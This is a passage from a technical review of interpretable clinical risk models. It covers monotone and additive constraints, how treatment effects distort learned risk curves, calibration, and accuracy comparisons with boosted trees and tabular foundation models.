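| Lowest | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 18.5% |
| Highest | 36% | 12% | 18.5% |

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm averages the last two groups because observed risk falls from 25% to 12%, which breaks the rising order. A flexible monotone network trained on the same patients would approach the same values, which are also the maximum-likelihood estimates under the monotone constraint.

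The constraint raises the estimate for the highest group from 12% to 18.5%, which is closer to the untreated risk but still about half of it. It also lowers the estimate for the third group from 25%, which was correct, to 18.5%. The constraint therefore spreads the effect of treatment over two groups instead of removing it. The average predicted risk stays at 14.25%, so a check of overall calibration would not reveal the problem.

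Whether the constrained model leads to better decisions depends on the threshold. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 16%, the unconstrained model selects only the third group, while the constrained model correctly selects both the third and fourth groups. If the threshold is 20%, the unconstrained model still selects the third group, but the constrained model selects nobody, although both groups would have risks well above 20% without treatment.

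The constraint only worsens predictions of actual outcomes. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.61 because the constrained model ranks the fourth group above the second, even though fewer patients in the fourth group die.

### Risk under current care and untreated risk

The disagreement between the two columns of the table arises because they answer different questions. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, separate the questions formally. Let T be the time at which a patient has the event, and T⁰ the time at which the same patient would have it if nobody ever started treatment. For a patient with measurements x, the two risks over a period t are

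risk under current care = P(T ≤ t | x)

untreated risk = P(T⁰ ≤ t | x)

A model trained on ordinary records estimates the risk under current care. van Geloven and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a British calculator of the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers selected people who were not taking statins at the start but ignored statins started later. Since statins lower the risk, the calculator underestimates the risk of a person who will never take them. A doctor who reads the result as an untreated risk may prescribe statins to too few people.

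The risk under current care is still the right quantity for some purposes, such as estimating how many deaths a hospital should expect or telling a family the likely outcome. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that any non-causal prediction model is futile or harmful, since such models aim to predict an outcome and not the effect of changing a risk factor.

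Problems start when researchers build a model to predict risk and then recommend it for treatment decisions. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of COVID-19 models, found that in 64% of the papers, researchers recommended their model for treatment decisions without an analysis suited to that use. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that follow a disease over time, which can forecast well under observed care and still fail on questions about interventions.

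Two of the outcomes that VIE predicted, death or ventilation and death or transfer to intensive care, follow what van Geloven and colleagues call a composite strategy, which counts either the event or the start of treatment. A composite outcome can reverse a dip in risk caused by treatment. If doctors send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, every transfer counts as an event and asthma raises the predicted risk. But the model then partly predicts what doctors do, and its predictions go wrong at a hospital with different rules for transfer.

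Even a correct estimate of untreated risk does not determine who should be treated. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that the patients at highest risk are not always those who benefit most. A patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant may gain nothing from a heart-lung machine, while another patient at the same risk may gain a great deal. They also describe how a model can confirm its own errors. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 9% chance of survival, and a hospital denies the machine to anyone below 10%. More of them then die, and a model retrained on the new records gives the group a 0% chance of survival.

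### Four ways to handle a curve that turns

If the turn is a healthy middle, the designer can constrain each side separately. For sodium, this means replacing one curve with two:

f₁(max(0, 140 − x)) + f₂(max(0, x − 140))

Both f₁ and f₂ can only rise, so risk grows with distance from 140 in either direction, at different rates. The designer has to choose the turning point, and no single value suits everyone. In the Irish data, risk was lowest from 139 to 144 for all deaths but from 135 to 141 for deaths from cardiovascular disease, and the curve was flatter in patients with poor kidney function. For creatinine, a designer could leave the low range unconstrained and require risk to rise only above that range.

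A second option is to train without constraints and inspect the curves. Lengerich and colleagues relied on this, because a constrained creatinine curve would have shown a plateau instead of a peak. Inspection also exposes problems in the data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. A monotone curve fitted to heart rate would treat the zeros as extremely slow heartbeats.

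After a model is trained, an expert can edit a suspicious curve. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. But with the term at zero, asthma itself neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk, and the data don't show how far above zero the redrawn value should be.

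Caruana advises against removing such variables before training. If asthma is missing, a related variable such as wheezing can take over part of its effect, and the pattern becomes harder to find. The same thing can happen when a designer constrains one curve during training but not those of related variables. If the creatinine curve is not allowed to fall at high values, an unconstrained urea curve can fall instead and absorb the low mortality of the treated patients. Caruana also describes applying the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to a curve after training, which leaves the other curves unchanged.

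The remaining option is to model the treatment. In the four-group example, the score could be

score = b + f(creatinine) + treated × g(creatinine)

where "treated" is 1 or 0, f may only rise and g is free. With 1,000 patients in the highest group, 200 go untreated and 72 of them die, which gives the untreated risk of 36%. The log-odds without treatment then rise steadily through the four groups, from −2.94 to −1.73, −1.10 and −0.58, and treatment subtracts 2.18 in the last. A monotone constraint on f now matches medical knowledge, because f describes the disease without the treatment. To predict a new patient's untreated risk, the model sets "treated" to 0.

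The calculation is valid only if the 200 untreated patients resemble the 800 treated ones in everything that affects survival, apart from what the model adjusts for. If doctors treated the sickest, the untreated patients were healthier than average and 36% is too low. There must also be some untreated patients at every level of creatinine. A hospital that treats everyone above 3.5 mg/dL has no data on untreated risk above that value. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend data from randomised trials where possible.

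### What an encoder does with a turn

In a latent-level model, a U-shaped variable causes no difficulty. Two ReLU neurons are enough to measure the distance from normal sodium:

z = ReLU(x − 140) + ReLU(140 − x)

If z is the distance of serum sodium from 140, patients at 130 and 150 both have z = 10, and a curve that rises with z gives both a higher risk. The head keeps its monotone constraint, and the model loses no accuracy. But z no longer shows which side of normal the patient is on, which a doctor needs to know because extra water can help the patient at 150 and harm the one at 130.

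An encoder can absorb a treatment effect just as easily. In the four-group example, it could give the groups the latent values 1, 3, 4 and 2, in order of creatinine. The head then needs only a curve that rises from 5% at z = 1 to 12%, 15% and 25% at z = 2, 3 and 4. The model reproduces every observed risk exactly and the curve looks sensible, but the latent scale places patients with the highest creatinine next to those with the lowest. An unconstrained curve of risk against creatinine would have shown the dip, and even a constrained one would have shown a suspicious plateau.

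To find the dip, a researcher has to examine the whole model, from the measurements to the predicted risk. A partial dependence plot does this by setting creatinine to the same value for every patient, averaging the predicted risks, and repeating the calculation for other values. Borgonovo, Baucells and colleagues (2025), in *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling*, compared such plots with several other summaries of a variable's average effect, including correlation coefficients. Of these, only partial dependence always agreed with the true direction of a monotone model when the inputs were correlated. In clinical data, however, the method also scores patients who could hardly exist, such as one with a creatinine of 8 mg/dL and a normal urea. Borgonovo and colleagues advise considering the risk of such extrapolation before choosing a plot. When that risk is under control,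 they also advise drawing a separate line for each patient, which can reveal a dip that affects only some patients, such as those whom doctors would have put on dialysis.

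## What additivity and monotonicity cost in accuracy

An additive monotone model can lose accuracy in two ways. A sum of separate curves misses interactions between variables, and a curve that only rises or only falls misses real changes in direction, such as the rise in risk at both ends of the sodium range. Either loss can occur without the other, since an additive model can have curves that change direction and a monotone model can include interactions. Most clinical comparisons measure only the loss from missing interactions.

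### What each restriction rules out

Suppose two conditions are each harmless alone but dangerous together. Apart from a constant, the true log-odds of death are 0 for patients with neither condition or only one, and 2 for patients with both. An additive model has to give each condition a fixed contribution, whether or not the patient has the other. If the four combinations of conditions are equally common, the least-squares fit is −0.5 for patients with neither condition and adds 1 for each condition.

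| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True log-odds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Best additive fit | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| True risk, with a constant of −3 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Risk after training an additive logistic model | 2.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 24.2% |

The trained model overestimates the risk of patients with one condition by more than half and underestimates the risk of the other two groups. Its average prediction is correct, however, and its AUC is 0.725, the same as that of the true risks. It ranks patients with one condition above patients with neither, but these groups are equally likely to die, so this ordering does not change the AUC on average. An interaction can therefore distort individual risk predictions without lowering the AUC.

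Other interactions ruin the ranking. Suppose a drug helps patients with a disease and harms those without it, so that the log-odds of a bad outcome are 2 for untreated patients with the disease and treated patients without it, and 0 for everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, the best additive fit is 1 for everybody, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how common the combination is. If only 1% of patients in the first example had both conditions, and the rest were spread evenly over the other three groups, the least-squares fit for patients with both would be about 0.17 instead of the true value of 2. The model's average error would be small, but its prediction would be far too low for the patients most at risk.

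Requiring monotonicity does not reduce accuracy if the true curve never changes direction. It can reduce error when data are scarce, as in Chen and Zhang's simulations, because noise then often puts neighbouring groups in the wrong order. If the true risk of death is 20% in one age group and 22% in the next older group, the younger group will have more deaths in over a third of samples with 50 patients per group, but in less than 1% of samples with 5,000 per group.

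### Additive models on patient data

The original tests of the neural additive model give an early estimate of how much accuracy a model loses by being additive. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost can represent interactions because one tree can split on several variables. They also tested the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from boosted trees. For deaths in intensive care, they reported AUCs of 0.791 for logistic regression, 0.830 for the neural additive model, 0.835 for the EBM and 0.844 for XGBoost.

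Replacing straight lines with curves gained about 0.04, and using boosted trees with interactions gained about 0.01 more. The standard deviations across five folds were 0.006 to 0.009, so the second gain is hardly larger than the noise. The additive models' curves were unconstrained, so monotonicity did not contribute to these differences.

The loss was larger for California house prices, where the neural additive model's error was 14% higher than an unrestricted network's. Location probably explains part of this, since latitude or longitude alone gives little information about where a house is.

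Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, trained an additive network to predict death in hospital after surgery, using 59,985 operations at one institution. They compared it with logistic regression on 11,997 test patients, 87 of whom died. The additive network had a higher AUC, 0.921 (95% interval 0.895–0.95) against 0.912 (0.879–0.94), but a lower average precision, 0.176 (0.109–0.26) against 0.207 (0.127–0.30). These deaths are too few to tell whether curves predict better than straight lines. Lee and colleagues did not train an unrestricted model on the same inputs, so the study does not measure how much additivity reduces accuracy. They left the curves unconstrained, and one lowered the predicted risk as anaesthesia lasted longer.

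### Competing risks

Two related models handle competing risks, in which one event prevents another. A patient who dies of cancer, for example, can no longer die of heart disease. *CRISP-NAM* (Ramachandram and Raval, 2025) uses one network per variable and gives each variable a separate curve for every type of event. *Predicting Post-Discharge Foot Complications for People with Diabetes in Ontario* (Ramachandram, Löffler and colleagues) introduces CRISPNAM-FG, which adapts this model to predict the probability of each event over time more directly. Neither model constrains its curves. Each paper compares its model with DeepHit, a neural network without the additive restriction.

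The table gives AUCs for the main event at the median event time, with standard deviations over five folds.

| Data | Patients | CRISP-NAM | CRISPNAM-FG | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham, cardiovascular disease | 4,434 | 0.832 ± 0.028 | 0.832 ± 0.007 | 0.831 ± 0.012 |
| Critically ill adults, cancer death | 9,105 | 0.802 ± 0.092 | 0.848 ± 0.027 | 0.640 ± 0.222 |
| Chronic liver disease, death | 312 | 0.958 ± 0.028 | 0.968 ± 0.023 | 0.965 ± 0.028 |
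| Ontario diabetes, foot complication | 107,836 | – | 0.763 ± 0.047 | 0.689 ± 0.014 |
| Synthetic data | 30,000 | 0.660 ± 0.041 | – | 0.833 ± 0.010 |

The differences on the Framingham and liver data are negligible. DeepHit's score for the critically ill patients varied so much between folds that its low average probably reflects unstable training more than an advantage of additive models.

The Ontario data come from 29 hospitals. Ramachandram, Loefler and colleagues (2025) give the cohort size in an earlier version of the paper, *Interpretable Fine-Gray Deep Survival Model for Competing Risks*. On these data, CRISPNAM-FG had a clearly higher AUC than DeepHit, but the two models were almost equal on the concordance index, another measure of ranking (0.702 against 0.704). The results therefore show no loss from additivity and only weak evidence of a gain.

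The loss of accuracy is large on the synthetic data. Ramachandram and Raval attribute it partly to squared effects in the formula that generated the data, but a one-variable curve can represent a square. The formula also uses a sum of terms directly as the parameter of the distribution of event times, whereas CRISP-NAM adds its contributions on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a sum is not a sum of separate curves, so an additive model on that scale cannot reproduce the formula.

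### Heart transplants

In *Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an additive network with nine inputs to predict death within a year of a heart transplant. Their US registry data covered 81,327 transplants after exclusions. On 15,200 recent transplants, they reported an AUC of 0.827 (0.821–0.833), compared with 0.643 for a standard risk score and 0.773 for an older neural network. They did not constrain the curves to be monotonic, and the one for the recipient's age was U-shaped. They also did not train an unrestricted model on the same nine inputs, so the lead over the older network does not show that additivity preserves accuracy.

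The results from other countries are less clear. The paper's text gives AUCs of 0.789 for a central and western European registry and 0.776 for a Scandinavian one, but one of its tables gives 0.770 and 0.750. A fourth cohort, from a Chinese hospital, had only 14 patients.

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, using data on 50,356 US heart transplants. They trained their models on transplants from 2000 to 2016 and tested them on 9,255 from 2020 to 2022. In 859 of the test cases, the patient died within a year. They then converted five existing models, including a neural network, random forests and XGBoost, into sums of one- and two-variable effects. Each sum can be drawn as a nomogram, a chart from which a doctor reads off points and adds them.

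Their criterion required a nomogram to keep more than 90% of the original model's discrimination above chance. If the original AUC was 0.65, for example, the nomogram's entire 95% confidence interval had to lie above 0.635. All five nomograms passed. Interactions among three or more variables therefore contributed little, although the original models discriminated only modestly, so there was little discrimination to lose.

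The three nomograms derived from machine-learning models did not differ detectably in performance from a GAM and an EBM that Pigot and colleagues trained directly, but the nomograms outperformed a neural additive model. The GAM is also additive, so the neural additive model probably did worse because of how it learned its curves.

### Calibration

Poor calibration can outweigh a small lead in AUC. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model with an AUC of 0.73 that overestimates every risk by 15 percentage points. A model with an AUC of 0.71 and accurate probabilities would be more useful, because doctors and patients act on the size of the risk.

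The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration. Lower scores are better, and predicting a 50% risk for everyone gives a score of 0.25. The scores below are for the same events and times as the AUCs above.

| Data | CRISP-NAM | CRISPNAM-FG | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 0.320 | 0.202 | 0.101 |
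| Critically ill adults | 0.380 | 0.307 | 0.089 |
| Chronic liver disease | 0.184 | 0.249 | 0.130 |
| Ontario diabetes | – | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Two of CRISP-NAM's scores are worse than those of a model that always predicts 50%, even though its AUCs on the same data are 0.80 or higher. Ramachandram and Raval suggest that the training loss is responsible, because it rewards ordering patients correctly and gives extra weight to rarer events. The absolute level of risk is calculated separately after training. Additivity does not require such a loss. An additive logistic model with an unpenalised constant, fitted by maximum likelihood, reproduces the overall event rate of its training data exactly, so its errors lie within subgroups, as in the example of the two conditions. Pigot and colleagues found that their nomograms generally preserved the calibration of the original models.

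Zhou, Sun and colleagues included a calibration penalty in their heart-transplant network and reported a ratio of expected to observed deaths of 1.01 on the US test data. Their Brier score of 0.115 is hard to reconcile with that ratio. In the 2020 to 2022 transplants that Pigot and colleagues used, 9.3% of patients died within a year. At that rate, predicting 9.3% for everyone would give a better Brier score, about 0.084.

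### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Medical comparisons often involve few events and poorly tuned competitors. General benchmarks are larger and include stronger models, although most of their datasets are not clinical. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten expected wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

With tuning and ensembling, the EBM had a rating of 1292 in 2025, compared with 1532 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method without the additive restriction. This gap implies that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of tasks. With default settings the two were nearly equal, at 1202 and 1206. Across the benchmark's datasets, the best method's error was on average 14.4% lower than the tuned EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. If the error is 1 − AUC, a 14.4% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about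 0.83. The standard EBM software adds some pairwise terms by default, so a strictly additive model might do worse.

Tabular foundation models have since moved well ahead of boosted trees on the same benchmark. Researchers train these neural networks in advance on many datasets, and the networks can then use a new table of training examples to make predictions without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1866 for its standard model and 1382 for tuned CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, which implies that the foundation model would win about 94 of 100 comparisons. In a leaderboard of 99 methods, *TabAbax* (2026) lists the same foundation model at 1859 and tuned and ensembled LightGBM at 1411. Ratings depend on which methods are compared, so those from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable, but the best flexible models are now probably much further ahead of additive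 ones than they were in 2025.

Results are more mixed for hospital data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that TabPFN did not consistently outperform established methods on a set of clinical prediction tasks. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* placed both TabPFN and CatBoost in the top tier on eight hospital datasets, two of which had only about 300 patients. Both studies appeared before TabPFN-3.5, so they may understate how well the newest models perform.

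*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many variables, but they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. A hospital with a few hundred events may have too little data to learn such interactions even if they exist.

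### Adding pairwise terms

A designer can recover part of the loss by adding a function for some pairs of inputs:

score = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

In the two-condition example, the additive fit misses each true value by 0.5. Adding a pairwise term equal to 0.5 for patients with neither or both conditions, and −0.5 for patients with exactly one, makes the model exact.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of variables. Pigot and colleagues had 22 variables, and so 231 candidate pairs, and used a sparsity penalty to select a few. Lee and colleagues left pairs out to keep the interpretation uncluttered, and Ramachandram and Raval left them out because a reader can inspect each single-variable curve on its own.

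Pairwise terms also complicate monotonicity, because the constraint has to apply to a variable's total effect and not to each part. In the example, acquiring the first condition adds 1 through its own curve. If the patient lacks the second condition, the pairwise term falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the total does not change. If the patient has the second condition, the pairwise term rises by 1, so the total rises by 2. The total never decreases, but under the usual centring, requiring the same of each part would rule out this correct model.

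Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Blood Transfusion Need and Dose*, combined monotonicity with limits on interactions in boosted trees for 849 patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, 194 of whom received a transfusion. Among other constraints, predicted risk could only rise with clotting time and only fall with haemoglobin. The trees could combine only pairs of variables, such as systolic blood pressure and pulse, that ranked among the five strongest interactions in at least four of five folds.

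Including the approved pairs improved the Brier score. At a hospital held out for testing, the full model's AUC was 0.971, compared with 0.920 for ordinary XGBoost. But Li and colleagues also reweighted subgroups of patients, so it is unclear what the monotone constraints contributed to the gain.

### The prostate cancer study

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of monotonicity by training XGBoost with and without monotone constraints and keeping everything else the same. Both versions could represent interactions, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of additivity.

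The data came from a US cancer registry and covered 85,432 men diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation. The models used 23 variables to predict whether a man would survive ten years after treatment, as 74.9% did. To choose the constraints, the team asked five clinicians how an increase in each variable should affect survival with everything else held constant. The team then discussed the variables on which most of the clinicians agreed with its main clinical collaborator.

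The resulting list had nine variables, and predicted survival could only fall as any of them increased. They were age, a comorbidity score, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), the overall cancer stage, its three components (tumour, lymph nodes and metastases), and the two Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look.

When trained on 68,345 patients, both versions had an AUC of 0.77 on the 17,087 test patients. But the unconstrained version predicted that survival would rise and fall irregularly with tumour stage, PSA and the second Gleason pattern, even in ranges with many patients, so more data had not removed the problem. The constrained version's curves ran in the expected direction throughout.

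Vallon and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 18 training sizes from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 training sets for each size. The constraints improved the AUC and average precision only with 100 or 200 training patients. From 300 onwards, the two versions performed about equally well. Their predictions for individual patients came closer together as the training set grew, but the difference levelled off above zero.

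To check whether XGBoost was so flexible that any constraint would have been harmless, the team reversed all nine directions, so that predicted survival could only rise with age, stage and the other variables. Performance was significantly worse at every training size. The clinicians' directions therefore matched real patterns in the data, and the comparison could detect wrong ones.

The last part of the study tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model. Six clinicians each compared the two models for 36 patients, making 216 comparisons. For each patient they saw one chart per model, showing the five variables that most affected the prediction and the size and direction of each effect. They were not told which model was which. The models were trained on sets of 400 patients, a size at which they performed similarly but their predictions often had different explanations.

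The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2–54.2), which is consistent with guessing. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 for either choice. The odds of choosing the constrained model rose by about a third for each unit of difference between the two explanations (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as a first sign that clinicians can tell such models apart. The evidence is weak, because only one clinician assessed each patient's case and there was no preference overall. The charts also showed explanations for single patients, and a plot of survival against tumour stage would have shown an effect in the wrong direction more clearly.

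### Why latent-level models largely escape

In a latent-level model, the encoder can capture interactions and non-monotonic effects before the additive monotone head, which is consistent with VIE's strong results against ordinary networks. For the two conditions, the encoder can return z = 1 for patients with both and z = 0 for everyone else, so the head needs only the contribution 2z to fit all four groups exactly. In practice, the model may still lose some accuracy because a few latent dimensions may leave out useful information, and a small dataset may not be enough for the encoder to learn the right combinations.

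In exchange, a doctor who sees a contribution of 2 from z cannot tell that the contribution requires both conditions, and the designer can no longer use the head to enforce medical knowledge about measured variables. The head therefore cannot provide the benefit that the nine constraints gave Vallon and colleagues on their smallest training sets.

A monotone encoder would restore the clinical directions, because if every latent dimension rises with every measured variable, and the score rises with every latent dimension, then the score rises with every measured variable. Such a model could still represent the dangerous combination of two conditions. But it would again lose accuracy on variables like sodium, where both low and high values are risky, unless the designer first split them at their healthy middle.

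### Is there a general trade-off?

In a well-known paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. When data are structured and the variables are meaningful, she wrote, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared. If many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. An interpretable model also helps researchers find mistakes and improve the next version, as when the additive pneumonia model revealed heart rates recorded as 0.

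*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) describes additive models as a strong choice for large sets of medical records, particularly when boosted trees are used to learn their curves. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what a complex one adds.

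Restricting a model to be additive can reduce its accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the unrestricted model had an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM had 0.900. The proposed alternative is to keep the accurate model and describe it with curves computed afterwards. If the variables are independent, partial dependence curves give the best additive summary of a model. But clinical variables such as creatinine and urea are far from independent, and the summary still leaves out the interactions that made the original model more accurate.

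The importance of interpretability also depends on the model's purpose. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) notes that some researchers put predictive performance before interpretability in clinical AI. If a hospital uses a score only to estimate how many beds it will need, doctors never have to question an individual patient's prediction, so even a small gain in accuracy is worth having.

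The relevant comparison may also be with a weaker tool already in use. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), unrestricted XGBoost outperformed an interpretable fall-risk score, but the interpretable score was still substantially better than the hospital's existing one.

The evidence supports Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not inevitable, but not the stronger claim that there is usually none. Additive models are clearly less accurate on the broad benchmarks, while in most of the clinical comparisons the difference in AUC is about 0.01 to 0.02 or too small for the data to detect. The existence of many equally accurate models, which Rudin uses in her argument, also makes it harder to choose among them. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different ways of training additive models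 can produce contradictory curves with equal accuracy, so high accuracy does not show which of several readable models a doctor should believe. It also found that models using only a few variables could miss patterns in rare groups of patients.

An unconstrained model may be the wrong baseline for judging how much accuracy is lost to monotonicity. Tan (2026) argues in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that such a model is not a real option where a score must be monotone, as in some regulated lending. Boosted trees with monotone constraints already meet the requirement, so a new monotone network should have to beat them. A hospital that insists on the nine directions in the prostate cancer study could apply the same test by comparing an additive monotone network with constrained XGBoost on the same patients. Any remaining gap would show how much accuracy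 the hospital gives up for separate curves.
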